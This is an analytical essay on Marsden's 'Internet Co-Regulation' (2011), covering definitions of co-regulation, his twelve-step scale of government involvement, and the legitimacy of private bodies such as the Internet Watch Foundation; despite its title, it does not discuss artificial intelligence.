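# Christopher Marsden's "Internet Co-Regulation" (2011) and its use for artificial intelligence

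## What the book asks and what it means by co-regulation

Christopher Marsden's *Internet Co-Regulation* (2011) is about who makes and enforces the rules of the Internet in Europe. Marsden argues that the defining feature of the Internet in Europe is co-regulation, in which private bodies write or police most of the rules, while the state sets the framework for their work or keeps the power to take it over.

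The book grew out of two research projects that the European Commission paid for. Marsden (2005), in *Information Society*, reported on the first, a two-year study at Oxford, which found that the practice and effectiveness of industry self-policing varied widely across Europe. The second ran at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, where Marsden, Simmons and colleagues (2008), in *Options for and Effectiveness of Internet Self- and Co-Regulation*, examined 21 cases. The Commission wanted help with its impact assessments, in which officials compare policy options before proposing a law. Cave and Marsden (2008), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies in the Internet*, quote the project's brief, which was to find when self- and co-regulation "could best enable innovation in Europe while upholding safety, security and fundamental rights". They warn that the cases were a snapshot of the best and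 most representative practice in the larger member states. The cases are therefore a fair basis for describing how these bodies work, but a weaker one for describing practice across Europe as a whole.

### The claim that nobody could regulate the Internet

Marsden was writing against the 1990s idea that states should let the Internet govern itself. The American lawyers David Johnson and David Post argued for this in 1996 because the Internet crossed borders so freely. The Clinton administration similarly declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce. Jack Goldsmith, an early critic, replied that ordinary law, including the rules that decide which country's law applies to a cross-border dispute, could handle online conduct. Lawrence Lessig, another, worried that if governments held back, new monopolies would do the regulating.

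The hands-off view lost support after 2000. The dot-com crash discredited light regulation, and governments reasserted themselves after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fraud and spam spread, and copyright owners went to court. A French court had already ruled in 2000 that Yahoo!, an American company, must obey French criminal law on hate speech.

In *The Regulated End of Internet Law* (2020), Marsden describes three positions that people held in 1997 on how to regulate the Internet. Some trusted its engineers and users to regulate themselves. Broadcasters, telephone companies and newspapers wanted the state to regulate it. A third group thought state involvement was inevitable once everyone was online, but wanted state regulation to adapt to the Internet and respect human rights. Marsden belongs to this third group and calls the approach it wanted co-regulation.

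### The central question

In his opening chapter, *States, firms and legitimacy of regulation* (2011), Marsden asks, "Is Internet regulation a paradigm of constitutionally responsive co-regulation?" Answering this requires a separate test for each of the main words.

Marsden asks whether the Internet is a "paradigm" of co-regulation, meaning a model case compared with fields such as finance or the environment.

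In a passage quoted in a review of the book, Marsden gives "constitutionally" two senses. The first is procedural and covers fair hearings, transparency, participation by those affected, and a regulator independent of the firms it regulates. The second concerns privacy and free expression, the rights that online rules affect most often.

"Responsive" comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If a firm keeps breaking the rules, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and at the tip takes away the firm's licence. Most cases end near the base because firms know that harsher penalties will follow. Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the bottom, self-regulation that the state enforces above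 it, and direct legal command higher still. In this scheme, co-regulation is an intermediate level that the state can move up to or beyond.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in 2008 that a firm's compliance record gives a regulator too little information. Under what they called "really responsive" regulation, the regulator also considers how firms think and operate, what other institutions surround them, how its own tools interact, how well it is performing, and how all of this changes. Marsden based his method on their revision, which allowed him to judge Internet bodies on their merits rather than by their resemblance to a broadcasting authority.

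### Three forms of regulation

In state regulation, a legislature makes the rules and a public authority or a court enforces them. In self-regulation, firms or users make the rules and the state has no formal role. In co-regulation, a private body writes or enforces the rules within a framework that the state sets, approves or can replace. A backstop power is a legal power that lets the state step in when the private body fails.

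Australia uses all three in broadcasting and telecommunications. In training slides from 2014, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) defines self-regulation as guidelines that an industry writes and enforces itself. Under co-regulation, the industry writes codes and registers them with ACMA. Direct regulation covers licence conditions and the standards that ACMA sets.

Marsden defines co-regulation more loosely. His second chapter, *Internet co-regulation and constitutionalism* (2011), treats it as a family of arrangements that share "a complex interaction of general legislation and a self-regulatory body". In a 2012 article with the same main title, he treats a scheme as self-regulation when neither a national government nor EU law has a formal part in it. Co-regulation therefore requires some legislation and some private body, but Marsden does not require the legislation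 to come first or to contain any particular power.

The European Union's institutions used a much stricter definition. In the Inter-Institutional Agreement on Better Law-Making of 2003, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission defined co-regulation as a mechanism in which a legislative act entrusts recognised private parties with reaching objectives that the legislature has already set. Verbruggen (2017), in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation*, reports the suggestion that the institutions had in mind the "New Approach" to product rules of the 1980s, in which legislation states the essential requirements and private standards bodies work out the detail. The same Agreement defined self-regulation as common European guidelines that firms, unions or associations adopt among themselves and for themselves. It ruled out both methods where fundamental rights are at stake.

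ACMA puts less weight on the order of events than on what happens when a code fails. *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2010) describes industry and government developing, administering and enforcing a solution together, with "a legislative backstop", and lists six forms the legislation can take. In some, the legislature delegates the power to regulate to the industry. In others, it requires a code and imposes one if none appears, or holds in reserve a power to make a voluntary code compulsory. That last form cannot meet the European definition of 2003, because the legislature has not entrusted the task to anyone.

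Marsden also borrows a list of five types from the media scholars Stefaan Verhulst and Michael Latzer. In order of decreasing state involvement, they are: co-regulation, state-supported self-regulation, collective self-regulation by an industry, the internal rules of a single company, and self-protection by users, for example by filtering what they see. State-supported self-regulation is the useful addition, because the 2003 definitions had no good place for schemes that the government has helped without giving them a basis in law.

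In his 2020 chapter, Marsden calls the 2003 Agreement "virtually a constitutional document in European law". It did little to guide practice. Verbruggen cites a count showing that officials considered co-regulation as an option in six of the Commission's first 70 impact assessments. He also cites a 2008 finding that the EU had adopted none of the environmental agreements the Commission promised in 2002.

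The new Agreement that replaced the old one in 2016 does not define co-regulation. A working definition remained in the Commission's Better Regulation Toolbox of 2015, which is non-binding guidance for officials. It stays close to the 2003 text, except that the objectives may now come from "legislation or other policy documents". The Commission also admits in the Toolbox that pure self-regulation is uncommon, and that the Commission is usually involved in starting it at EU level.

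### Statute, and the threat of statute

Marsden distinguishes two ways the state can create a private regulator. De jure co-regulation rests on a statute that in effect requires an industry to regulate itself or face consequences. His British examples are Nominet, the registry for .uk addresses, and the Authority for Television on Demand, both covered by the Digital Economy Act 2010. De facto co-regulation arises without such a statute, when regulators have used what he calls "their powers of extreme persuasion" on firms that know what the regulator could do to them.

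Suppose a minister tells a trade association to write a code of conduct by the end of the year or face a bill in parliament. The association writes the code, and the minister drops the bill. Under the 2003 Agreement this is not co-regulation, because there is no legislative act. It also falls short of the EU's 2007 audiovisual directive, whose drafters asked for at least a "legal link" between the private scheme and the national legislator. ACMA would look for a backstop in legislation, which here was only threatened. Just and Latzer (2004), in *Self- and Co-Regulation in the Mediamatics Sector*, reserve the term for self-regulation with an explicit legal basis, which this code lacks.

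The code qualifies as co-regulation, or very nearly does, under Marsden's 2020 account of de facto co-regulation, but it is self-regulation under his 2012 article because a threat gives the state no formal role.

The most workable test for co-regulation is whether the power to impose binding rules already exists when the industry signs its code. A regulator that has this power but chooses to wait is holding a backstop power, and firms negotiate knowing it could be used. A minister who still needs a parliamentary majority has no such power. The threat may lapse with the next election, and then nobody can hold the industry association to its code. Calling a code voluntary doesn't determine whether it is co-regulation. Cave and Marsden describe proposals in Britain and France under which Internet providers would police copyright "voluntarily" but pay fines if they did not, which they rightly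 class as a form of co-regulation.

Drawing the line there excludes some lasting institutions that grew out of political pressure with no law behind it. In the early 1990s the Commission told the advertising industry to coordinate its national codes or expect detailed European legislation. The industry set up the European Advertising Standards Alliance in 1992, and the Commission later endorsed its work. Verbruggen thinks one could argue that the result amounts to co-regulation, although no legislature had entrusted the Alliance with anything. The Commission's own consumer department complained in 2006 that the official definitions left out a "grey area" of schemes like this. Later directives on advertising gave industry codes a recognised supporting role. A scheme that began under a mere threat of legislation can therefore gain a legal footing later, so any classification of it should state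 the date it applies to.

### Why Marsden thinks co-regulation is alien to American law

The index to Marsden's *Internet Co-Regulation* lists five pages of the second chapter under co-regulation "as alien to US law". The difference is partly one of vocabulary. Brown and Marsden (2013), in *Mapping the Hard Cases*, trace the common use of the term to Australia in about 1989, where writers applied it to industry codes of conduct. American lawyers already used "coregulatory" to describe the division of powers between the states and the federal government.

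Europe and the United States also differ in how they intervene. According to Marsden's 2020 chapter, the European Commission is willing to fund standards and support self-regulation in advance, where American authorities would leave firms alone and bring a competition case afterwards. Congress tried to control online content in the Communications Decency Act of 1996, but the Supreme Court struck down part of that law the following year. European legislators have faced fewer such limits. Where judges are likely to annul a statute on online speech, the threat of one gives an industry less reason to write its own code.

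"Alien" is still too strong. The Securities and Exchange Commission has supervised the self-regulatory bodies of exchanges and brokers since the 1930s. This is co-regulation under every definition above except the EU's, which excludes it only because it requires a European statute. Brown and Marsden themselves mention two American scholars, Edward Balleisen and Philip Weiser, who want their country to use co-regulation more. By 2020 Marsden saw Europe and the United States gradually converging on it. The contrast between them is more accurate for online speech than for American regulation in general.

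### Whether the definition covers nearly everything

If co-regulation requires only some legislation and some private body, almost every industry seems to qualify. ACMA observes that self-regulation without any government or statutory involvement is rare, and textbook writers on regulation say much the same. The thesis that co-regulation is the defining feature of the Internet in Europe then risks being true by definition. Marsden broadens the idea further in his last chapter, *Internet co-regulation as part of the broader regulatory debate* (2011), although his second chapter had made a self-regulatory body part of the definition. He finds movement towards co-regulation "in almost all cases", and speaks of "arrangements" because several of them have no regulatory body, only users' own norms, a dominant company's contract terms and the design of the software.

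How common co-regulation appears therefore depends heavily on how it is defined and which schemes are counted. Verbruggen reports a study of EU-level schemes between 1990 and 2008 that found co- and self-regulation very marginal compared with ordinary legislation. That study covered European initiatives in every sector, while Marsden looked at Internet bodies, many of them national, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a reader who applied the 2003 definition to Marsden's book would find few examples of co-regulation in it.

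The best defence of Marsden's claim is that it concerns change over time. The claim that the state's share in regulation is growing could turn out to be false, so it is more informative than the claim that almost all regulation is mixed. Just and Latzer remark that categories of regulation are not right or wrong, only more or less helpful, and a single category that covers both a ministerial threat and a statutory mandate is not much help in measuring change. To show that change, Marsden needs finer divisions within the category, which he provides in a twelve-step scale.

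## The twelve-step scale and the bodies placed on it

Marsden calls his twelve steps a Beaufort scale, after the scale sailors use for wind. In his 2020 chapter, he explains that the wind stands for government pressure on a self-regulatory scheme, from calm at step 0 to a storm at step 11. Cave and Marsden published the scale in 2008 with the examples below, and Marsden sets it out again in the book's last chapter.

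| Step | Name | What government does | Examples in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Pure" unenforced self-regulation | Has informal contact only | Second Life (virtual world); Creative Commons (copyright licences) |
| 1 | Acknowledged self-regulation | Discusses the scheme without recognising or approving it | ATVOD (British video on demand) |
| 2 | Post-facto standardised self-regulation | Approves standards later | World Wide Web Consortium, or W3C (web standards) |
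| 3 | Standardised self-regulation | Approves standards formally | Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF (Internet standards) |
| 4 | Discussed self-regulation | Discusses principles in advance, but approves and audits nothing | IMCB (British mobile content) |
| 5 | Recognised self-regulation | Recognises the body and gives it an informal policy role | ISPA (Internet providers' association) |
| 6 | Co-founded self-regulation | Negotiates the body's creation, but has no role in its results | FOSI (website labels) |
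| 7 | Sanctioned self-regulation | Recognises the body and gives it a formal policy role, for instance through a committee | PEGI (games ratings); European mobile operators' code |
| 8 | Approved self-regulation | Discusses principles in advance, then recognises or approves the scheme | Hotlines for reporting illegal content |
| 9 | Approved compulsory co-regulation | Approves the scheme and audits its process | KJM (German youth protection); ICANN (global domain names) |
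| 10 | Scrutinised co-regulation | Does the same, and approves the budget and process every year | NICAM (Dutch film, television and games ratings) |
| 11 | Independent body with stakeholder forum | Imposes the scheme and pays for it through a tax or compulsory levy | ICSTIS (British premium-rate phone services) |

On the lowest steps, officials and the people running a scheme do little more than talk. Steps 2 and 3 concern the standards a body produces. At steps 5 to 8, government deals with the body itself, by recognising it, helping to found it, giving it a place in policy-making or approving its scheme. At step 9 the scheme becomes compulsory and officials check how it works. Step 10 adds yearly control of the budget, and at step 11 the state sets up the scheme and makes the industry pay for it. The word "independent" in step 11's name is confusing, since it can only mean independent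 of the industry.

Cave and Marsden count only steps 9 to 11 as co-regulation. They say that the two ends of the scale are rare in practice and that their classifications are approximate.

A higher step on the scale doesn't mean that a body works better. The IETF, at step 3, was the unchallenged leader in Internet standards, according to Marsden and colleagues. ICANN, at step 9, is on Cave and Marsden's list of bodies that lack effective enforcement, because it had done so little about rogue registrars, which sell domain names. The scale doesn't measure public funding either. A government may fund a standards body precisely because it wants to stay out of the field, and the W3C, at step 2, received European funding.

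### How the researchers gathered the evidence

The placements are based on the 21 RAND Europe case studies. Marsden and colleagues did most of the fieldwork between June and September 2007 and had two and a half days for each case, including the writing. They used the same template for every case, covering why the body existed, how it was organised and funded, what it did, how it enforced its rules, and whether it was reforming itself. They read charters, codes, accounts, minutes and tribunal records. They also interviewed more than 60 experts in all, aiming to speak to one person from each body and one outsider with a stake in it.

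They also ran a web survey, which drew 316 replies across the 21 cases. The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. The bodies and the researchers' personal contacts circulated it, and activists from Creative Commons and the W3C were especially keen to spread it. Many people skipped questions. Of the 19 who answered about the W3C, only two gave a figure for its annual budget, one saying $200,000 and the other $5 million.

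The interviews are more useful, though many interviewees had helped to run the bodies they described, including the chief executive of PEGI and the chief technology officer of Second Life's parent company. For seven of the newer schemes, Cave and Marsden found no independent evaluation to check these accounts against. The lack of independent evaluation matters more for judging how well a body performs than for placing it on the scale, because a government's formal role is usually on the public record.

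To choose its cases, the team mapped the field using categories from the United Nations Working Group on Internet Governance's 2005 work, which Marsden keeps in the book. One covers infrastructure and critical resources, such as domain names. A second covers the use of the Internet, including spam and security, and a third covers matters that reach well beyond the Internet, such as copyright and trade. The team then looked for schemes that other countries could copy, that were changing, and whose staff were willing to talk. It found very few bodies in the second category. The two it studied, an international network of anti-spam agencies and the "trustmark" seals for online shops, have no entry in the book's index. The book is therefore strongest on technical standards and on content, particularly content that might harm children.

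### Virtual worlds, social networks and licences

The book's third chapter covers the schemes with the least government involvement. One is Second Life, an online world that the San Francisco company Linden Lab opened in 2003. Its users, called residents, appear as characters and trade in Linden dollars. By 2007 the company claimed nine million residents, with about 30,000 online at a time. The rules came partly from the company's terms of service and partly from the residents' norms. The company banned gambling, and the main sanction for breaking rules was to suspend or expel a user. Problems in Second Life included simulated rape, fraud and the collapse of virtual banks.

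Marsden puts Second Life at step 0 because no government approved its rules or recognised a body to enforce them. The company was still subject to ordinary law, including the law against fraud. A harder problem is that Second Life was one company managing its customers, with no industry body. Cave and Marsden admit that such cases do not fit the classic model of a regulator for a whole industry. The scale therefore ranks a firm's contract terms alongside the work of trade associations and public commissions.

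The social network Bebo raises the same difficulty. It was the largest network in Ireland and its main users were European teenagers, so it appointed a chief safety officer in 2006 and had staff check profile photographs. Creative Commons, which Lawrence Lessig led, wrote standard licences that let authors share their work on stated terms. It could not punish anyone, so an author had to go to court if a user ignored the licence.

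### Standards and domain names

The fourth chapter covers bodies that keep the Internet running. The IETF has no formal members, and anyone can join the public mailing lists where participants settle technical standards by consensus. The W3C, which Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, has paying members and a director who can enforce decisions. ICANN, a Californian corporation that coordinates domain names worldwide, was supervised by the US Department of Commerce. In 2000 it tried public elections to its board and then gave them up.

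Nominet, the .uk registry, is a non-profit company founded in 1996, with about 3,000 members. In 2008 Marsden and colleagues reported that people saw it as an "exemplar" of non-profit self-regulation. It had a surplus of £16 million but was hard to govern, because any fundamental change to its mission required a poll of all members, most of whom took little interest.

The Digital Economy Act 2010 then gave ministers a backstop power to appoint a manager to run a registry that fails seriously, or to ask a court to change the registry's constitution. Marsden places Nominet at step 11, according to a table in a review that matches each body to a named step.

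Step 11 is too high for Nominet by the scale's own wording, which describes a body that government imposes and makes an industry pay for. The state did not set Nominet up, does not approve its budget and does not fund it through a levy. Nominet's income comes from domain name fees. ICSTIS, the original example at step 11, fits the description much better. The reserve power was also weaker than it looked in 2011, because ministers had to bring these sections of the Act into force, and the British government did not consult on doing so until 2023. Ministers could do this without a new Act of Parliament, so the power was still stronger than a threat to legislate, but a dormant power is not enough to place Nominet at step 11.

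The scale can also miss state pressure that has nothing to do with a registry's constitution. Nominet has suspended .uk domains in bulk at the request of the police, without a court order. A member of the public is far more likely to feel the state's influence through those requests than through a minister's power to replace the board.

### Ratings for games, films and phones

The fifth chapter covers bodies that regulate content, which range more widely across the scale than any other group. ICSTIS, later called PhonepayPlus, regulated British premium-rate phone lines, a market worth about £1.2 billion a year. It could fine companies up to £250,000 and was funded by a compulsory levy, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, had to approve its budget. Its subsidiary, the IMCB, classified adult content for mobile phone operators and had no formal relationship with Ofcom. The Dutch institute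 NICAM took over film and television ratings from the state. Companies classify their own material, while NICAM trains and audits their classifiers and reports to parliament.

PEGI (Pan-European Game Information) is at step 7, in the middle of the scale. Publishers pay a fee for each game and rate it under PEGI's rules, using methods that NICAM and the British Video Standards Council developed. In 2008 the ratings had no legal force, but governments sat on an advisory board. That formal committee puts PEGI above step 6, where officials only help to found the body. PEGI is below step 9 because no government had made the scheme compulsory or taken on auditing it.

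PEGI insisted that its founding was "co-regulatory". Marsden and colleagues did not accept such labels for bodies with no legal link to a national legislature. The review's table nevertheless puts PEGI Online, the branch for Internet games, at step 9. The European Commission helped pay for PEGI Online and a commissioner launched it in 2007, but neither made the scheme compulsory.

PEGI's position also depends on the country. MacSíthigh's *Co-regulation, video-on-demand and the legal status of audio-visual media* (2011) describes how the Digital Economy Act 2010 wrote a version of PEGI's standards into British law, with the Video Standards Council applying them. Once those provisions took effect in 2012, PEGI ratings were part of a statutory scheme in Britain but remained voluntary in countries whose laws did not mention them, so any single number for PEGI after that date is an average of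 several legal systems.

ATVOD, the Association for Television on Demand, moved furthest on the scale. In 2007 it was a voluntary group of six companies with hardly any resources and a very low profile. That year's EU audiovisual directive required member states to regulate on-demand services. MacSíthigh recounts that the British government decided in 2009 to give Ofcom the power to arrange co-regulation, and that Ofcom chose ATVOD as its preferred partner, subject to negotiation and structural reform.

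### Labels, hotlines and Internet providers

The sixth chapter covers the filtering and removal of content. The Internet Content Rating Association asked websites to label themselves so that parents could filter them. Few did, and the Family Online Safety Institute absorbed the association in 2007. INHOPE coordinates national hotlines where the public can report illegal material. The British hotline is the Internet Watch Foundation. Most of INHOPE's money came from the European Commission's Safer Internet programme. EuroISPA, an association of Internet providers with a staff of three, opposed any Europe-wide list of sites for its members to block. Its place on the scale is doubtful, since Cave and Marsden themselves say that its function is not regulatory.

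### Whether the placements are reliable

Thirteen bodies appear in both Cave and Marsden's 2008 table and the review's table of the book. Nine are on the same step in both, and four are on different steps. Marsden's 2020 chapter moves one of those four again.

| Body | Cave and Marsden, 2008 | The book, 2011 | Marsden's 2020 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATVOD | 1 | 10 | De jure co-regulation |
| IETF | 3 | 2 | 0 |
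| W3C | 2 | 5 | Not placed |
| Creative Commons | 0 | 1 | Not placed |

ATVOD's jump reflects a real change from a club to a regulator with legal backing, which a useful scale should show. The 2020 chapter gets the legal history slightly wrong, though. It attributes ATVOD's position to the Digital Economy Act 2010, whereas MacSíthigh traces it to secondary legislation that implemented the directive.

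The IETF did not change comparably. In 2007 it saw no pressing need for structural reform, and it went on making standards in much the same way. Marsden was now asking a different question about it. Officials may adopt an Internet standard after engineers have finished it, which suggests step 2 or 3. But if the scale measures how much government influences the people writing the standard, the IETF belongs at 0, because government hardly influences them. The second reading fits the wind metaphor better, but it would leave steps 2 and 3 with little purpose.

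The W3C's rise from 2 to 5 looks like another change of judgement. The 2008 case study already included the reasons for a higher placement, which were European funding and standards that took account of regulators' privacy concerns.

The underlying problem is that the scale combines several criteria in a single ranking: what government does with a body's standards, whether it recognises the body, whether it can compel anyone, and who controls the money. These do not always increase together. Nominet, for example, has a statutory backstop but complete control of its own budget. Readers have also understood the criteria differently. MacSíthigh describes the self-regulatory steps as varying with funding and oversight, although Cave and Marsden had said that their classification did not follow funding.

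The scale is still good enough for coarse comparisons, such as between ICSTIS and Second Life. A move of nine steps, like ATVOD's, is meaningful, but a difference of one or two steps is not. Finer comparisons would need written criteria for each step and two people to apply them separately to the same bodies.

### The direction of travel

Marsden's main conclusion from the cases concerns the "direction of travel", which he describes in the 2020 chapter as movement toward co-regulation from both self-regulation and state regulation. Self-regulatory bodies become co-regulatory, as ATVOD did. The state hands some of its own work to co-regulators, as the Dutch government did with NICAM, but not to pure self-regulators.

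A rough count supports Marsden for the years he studied. Four of the 15 examples in the 2008 table are at step 9 or above, compared with six of 16 in the table in the review of the book. ATVOD, Nominet and PEGI Online join this group, and the German commission KJM drops out. But two of the three additions are British and the third's placement is doubtful, so this is weak evidence for a trend across Europe.

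The reviewer also objected that the book was a snapshot of research done mainly between 2006 and 2010. Several of the bodies have since moved again, so the prediction can be checked. ATVOD lasted about five years as a co-regulator before Ofcom took back its work at the start of 2016. In February 2025 Ofcom also absorbed the successor to ICSTIS. Both cases went beyond co-regulation to state regulation. PEGI fits Marsden's prediction better, since it gained a statutory role in Britain and kept it. Nominet's case is mixed. The government eventually moved to activate its reserve powers, but when the company fell into crisis in 2021, its own members voted out the chairman.

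Regulation of large platforms has also shifted toward public authorities, as it did with ATVOD. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, the EU shielded Internet companies from liability for their users' content and encouraged voluntary codes. *The limits of internet self-regulation* (2024) contrasts this with the Digital Services Act of 2022, which gives the European Commission direct power over the largest platforms and search engines. The article likens the new system to the EU's regulation of telephone companies, in which public authorities dominate. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 goes at least as far, because Ofcom writes the codes of practice and can fine companies up to a tenth of their worldwide revenue. Co-regulation survives in the industry codes of conduct that the Digital Services Act provides for, but these supplement binding duties, whereas Marsden had expected private bodies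 to do most of the regulating.

Marsden was therefore right that the state would become more involved, but too confident that it would stop at co-regulation. ICANN is a large exception to the growth in state involvement. It stood at step 9 in both 2008 and 2011, largely because the US government supervised it. In October 2016 the government gave up that supervision and left ICANN to answer to a community of companies, engineers, governments and users, and ICANN has since moved down the scale.

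## When a private regulator is legitimate

Marsden's Beaufort scale ranks bodies by how far government is involved in them, but it doesn't show whether anyone should accept their decisions. To judge that, Marsden considers fair procedure and respect for fundamental rights, the two meanings he gives "constitutional". A body can violate rights even if its procedure is perfect.

### Tests for a regulatory body

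The first seven tests in the table come from these two meanings. Marsden compares his cases under headings that include funding, board composition and reporting. The last two tests come from *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation*, a 2013 review by Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales.

| Test | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Fair hearing | Can the people a decision affects put their case to someone neutral? |
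| Due process | Does the body follow published rules and give notice and reasons? |
| Independence | Can the firms it regulates steer its decisions? |
| Participation | Do users have a say in the rules? |
| Transparency | Can outsiders see the rules, the decisions and the accounts? |
| Privacy | Does the body collect only the personal data it needs? |
| Free expression | Does it remove only unlawful material? |
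| Funding | Who pays, and could one payer close it down? |
| Board composition | How many members come from outside the industry, and who chooses them? |
| Reporting | Does it publish results that others can check? |
| Appeals | Can someone outside the body overturn its decision? |
| Outside audit | Do independent inspectors visit regularly and publish what they find? |

The tests for legitimacy can conflict. Wider industry participation makes a regulator less independent, and a regulator that blocks illegal images can't publish its blocklist without showing people where to find them. For a regulator that can take speech offline, the most important tests are whether it notifies the people affected and lets them appeal to an outside body, because people can't challenge a mistake they never learn about.

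### The argument for a formal state role

Marsden's case for co-regulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Private bodies make decisions that affect people's rights.
2. Nobody elected these bodies, and they often answer to no one outside their industry.
3. A formal role for the state opens their decisions to review by courts and parliaments.
4. Co-regulation can therefore close the gap in legitimacy.

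The claim about rights is most convincing for filtering. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that lists web pages containing child abuse images so that Internet providers can block them. Its chief executive, Peter Robbins, told Marsden and colleagues in 2007 that the list covered well over 90% of domestic users. Most of the remaining users could not avoid it by choosing a small provider, because small providers bought their connections from companies such as BT that filtered the traffic first. The claim is weakest for Creative Commons, whose licences bind only people who choose to use the works. Standards bodies are in between. In *Mapping the Hard Cases*, Brown and Marsden point out that technical design influences what people can publish and read, but the engineers who write a standard don't remove anyone's pages.

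Private bodies are also unelected, but governments have failings too. Brown and Marsden write that states censor, that industry has captured regulators and legislators, notably over copyright, and that officials have shut civil society out of the discussion. The user groups that want a say in regulation are unelected as well. The state's advantage is that others can correct it. Voters can remove a government and a court can annul a censorship order, whereas someone whose page is on a private blocklist may have nowhere to complain. Capture is a harder problem. If the state gives legal force to a code that an industry wrote for itself, capture does more damage, so the tests of funding and board composition become more important.

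English law only partly supports the claim that a formal state role brings review by the courts. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Takeover Panel, a private body with no statutory basis, because its work was public. Twenty years later, in *YL v Birmingham City Council*, the House of Lords held that a private care home did not owe human rights duties to a resident whom the council had placed there. A formal link to the state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for review. Parliament reversed the result for such care home residents in 2008, and it could likewise write private regulators' duties into the law that recognises them.

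Co-regulation can close the gap if the state requires fair procedures and appeals to an outside body, but widens it if the state only demands more blocking.

### Potemkin regulators

Marsden uses the name "Potemkin regulator" for a body that looks like a regulator but has little money, activity or enforcement. The name comes from the village façades that General Potemkin supposedly built in 1787 to convince Catherine II of Russia that the countryside was prosperous. Marsden thinks such bodies are especially common in child protection and Internet gambling. In a passage quoted in a review, he calls them dangerous because they take on a job that government has abandoned, and do it "inadequately, incompetently and at a cost to themselves, governments and consumers".

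A façade of regulation makes action less likely than an open absence of regulation would, because ministers can use it as an excuse to do nothing and parents can believe that somebody is checking. Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties, a British civil liberties group, similarly complained that early website rating systems gave users "a false sense of security".

A body with a small budget is not necessarily a Potemkin regulator, because the problem it handles may also be small. Creative Commons can't punish anyone, but it doesn't claim to. A fair test compares what a body claims to do with what it does. The IWF is not a Potemkin regulator by that test, because in 2006 it processed 31,776 reports and added 10,656 addresses to its blocklist. Its problem is that it has real power and few outside checks.

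### The Internet Watch Foundation

In August 1996 the Metropolitan Police asked Internet providers to censor certain newsgroups (public discussion boards) and warned that it might otherwise have to prosecute them. The following month the industry agreed to set up the body that became the IWF. It is a company and, since 2005, a registered charity. No statute created it, although the police and prosecutors recognise its role in a memorandum. According to Marsden and colleagues, the police minister insisted that blocking might become compulsory unless all providers adopted it voluntarily. The state had great influence over the IWF without formal responsibility for it, and the IWF did not answer to Parliament.

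The IWF did better on funding and board composition. Its income of about £1.06 million in 2007–08 came from dozens of companies and the European Union, so it did not depend on a single firm. Only three of its ten board members came from the industry. But a council of the companies that funded it approved the budget and helped choose the board.

Its record on free expression was mixed. In the early 2000s it began having whole newsgroups removed, 272 by 2007, which took down lawful messages along with illegal ones. It was more careful with individual images. Macdonald found that it took no action when it was unsure whether a person was under 18, and that it set a higher threshold than the police did for the least serious category of image.

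The best-known dispute began in December 2008, when the IWF listed a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions, because it judged the original cover to be a potentially illegal image of a child. Users of several large providers lost access to the article's text as well as its picture. The filters sent their Wikipedia traffic through a few shared addresses, so Wikipedia could not tell users apart and many could no longer edit. The IWF had not warned Wikipedia. After an appeal, its board still considered the image potentially illegal but removed the page from the list within days, because the picture was old and widely available. That was a sensible outcome, but Wikipedia had the fame and lawyers to obtain it. Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* notes that companies using the list have often blocked pages without any notice or explanation, which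 leaves a less prominent publisher unaware that there is anything to appeal.

Marsden and colleagues could not establish how an individual might challenge an IWF decision. By 2013 anyone affected could appeal to an IWF manager and then to the police, whose view was final. Macdonald called this "insufficiently robust" and recommended that a retired judge make the final decision. He also wanted a human rights expert on the board and an independent inspection at least every two years. His criticisms are more convincing than his reassurances because the IWF's board had commissioned his audit and he had run the prosecution service that was its partner.

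Macdonald's main reassurance was that the courts would very probably review the IWF's decisions. He relied on *YL* to argue that whether courts can review a body depends on the work it does, though the private company in that case won. His better evidence was that the government helped create the IWF, that the IWF had an agreement with prosecutors, and that it received European funding. The board also promised him that it would never dispute the courts' power to review it. Together these points make review likely, but the board's promise is not a legal rule, and Macdonald cited no judgment about the IWF.

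Macdonald rejected the idea that a judge should approve each removal in advance. The IWF was identifying about 800 illegal items a month, and 56% of the abuse material hosted in Britain was removed within an hour. He argued that judges could not keep up and that every further viewing harmed the child again. But he also wrote that if the police took over the work, some judicial process would have to come first. The private arrangement therefore lets the state have material removed without a safeguard that its own officers would need. This is defensible for child abuse images, which are usually easy to recognise as illegal, but much less so for material whose legality is hard to judge. For that reason, Macdonald advised the IWF to stop dealing with adult pornography.

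The IWF has since narrowed its remit to child sexual abuse and appointed a retired High Court judge, Sir Mark Hedley, to lead its inspections. Large providers agreed in 2013 to show a warning page in place of blocked material, which tells readers about the block but does not notify the publisher. In 2014 the IWF began to search for material itself instead of waiting for reports, a change that Macdonald had warned could intrude further on privacy. In *IWF response to the House of Lords Communications Select Committee inquiry*, the charity said it received no money from the British government and would lose a source of funding after Brexit. If that source was its European grant, one of Macdonald's reasons for expecting judicial review no longer applies. But the Online Safety Act 2023 has brought the IWF's work closer to the state. Ofcom's codes under the Act recommend that certain services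 check for known abuse images and web addresses, which requires lists like those the IWF compiles.

### The European exclusion for fundamental rights

The EU's 2003 Agreement on law-making, as quoted by Cave and Marsden, barred both co-regulation and self-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". Under that rule, bodies like the IWF should hardly have existed at European level. Where co-regulation was allowed, the European Parliament and the Council could suggest changes to a draft scheme, object to it, or ask the Commission to propose legislation.

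A literal reading of the Agreement would rule out most of Marsden's content cases, since hotlines, filters and compulsory age ratings all limit what people can publish or see. A Commission contract supplied about 80% of the income of INHOPE, the hotlines' European association. The Commission broke no rule, because the Agreement covered the EU's own law-making and not grants to private bodies. But it was paying for work it could not have delegated by law, and Parliament lacked the power to object that it would have had under formal co-regulation.

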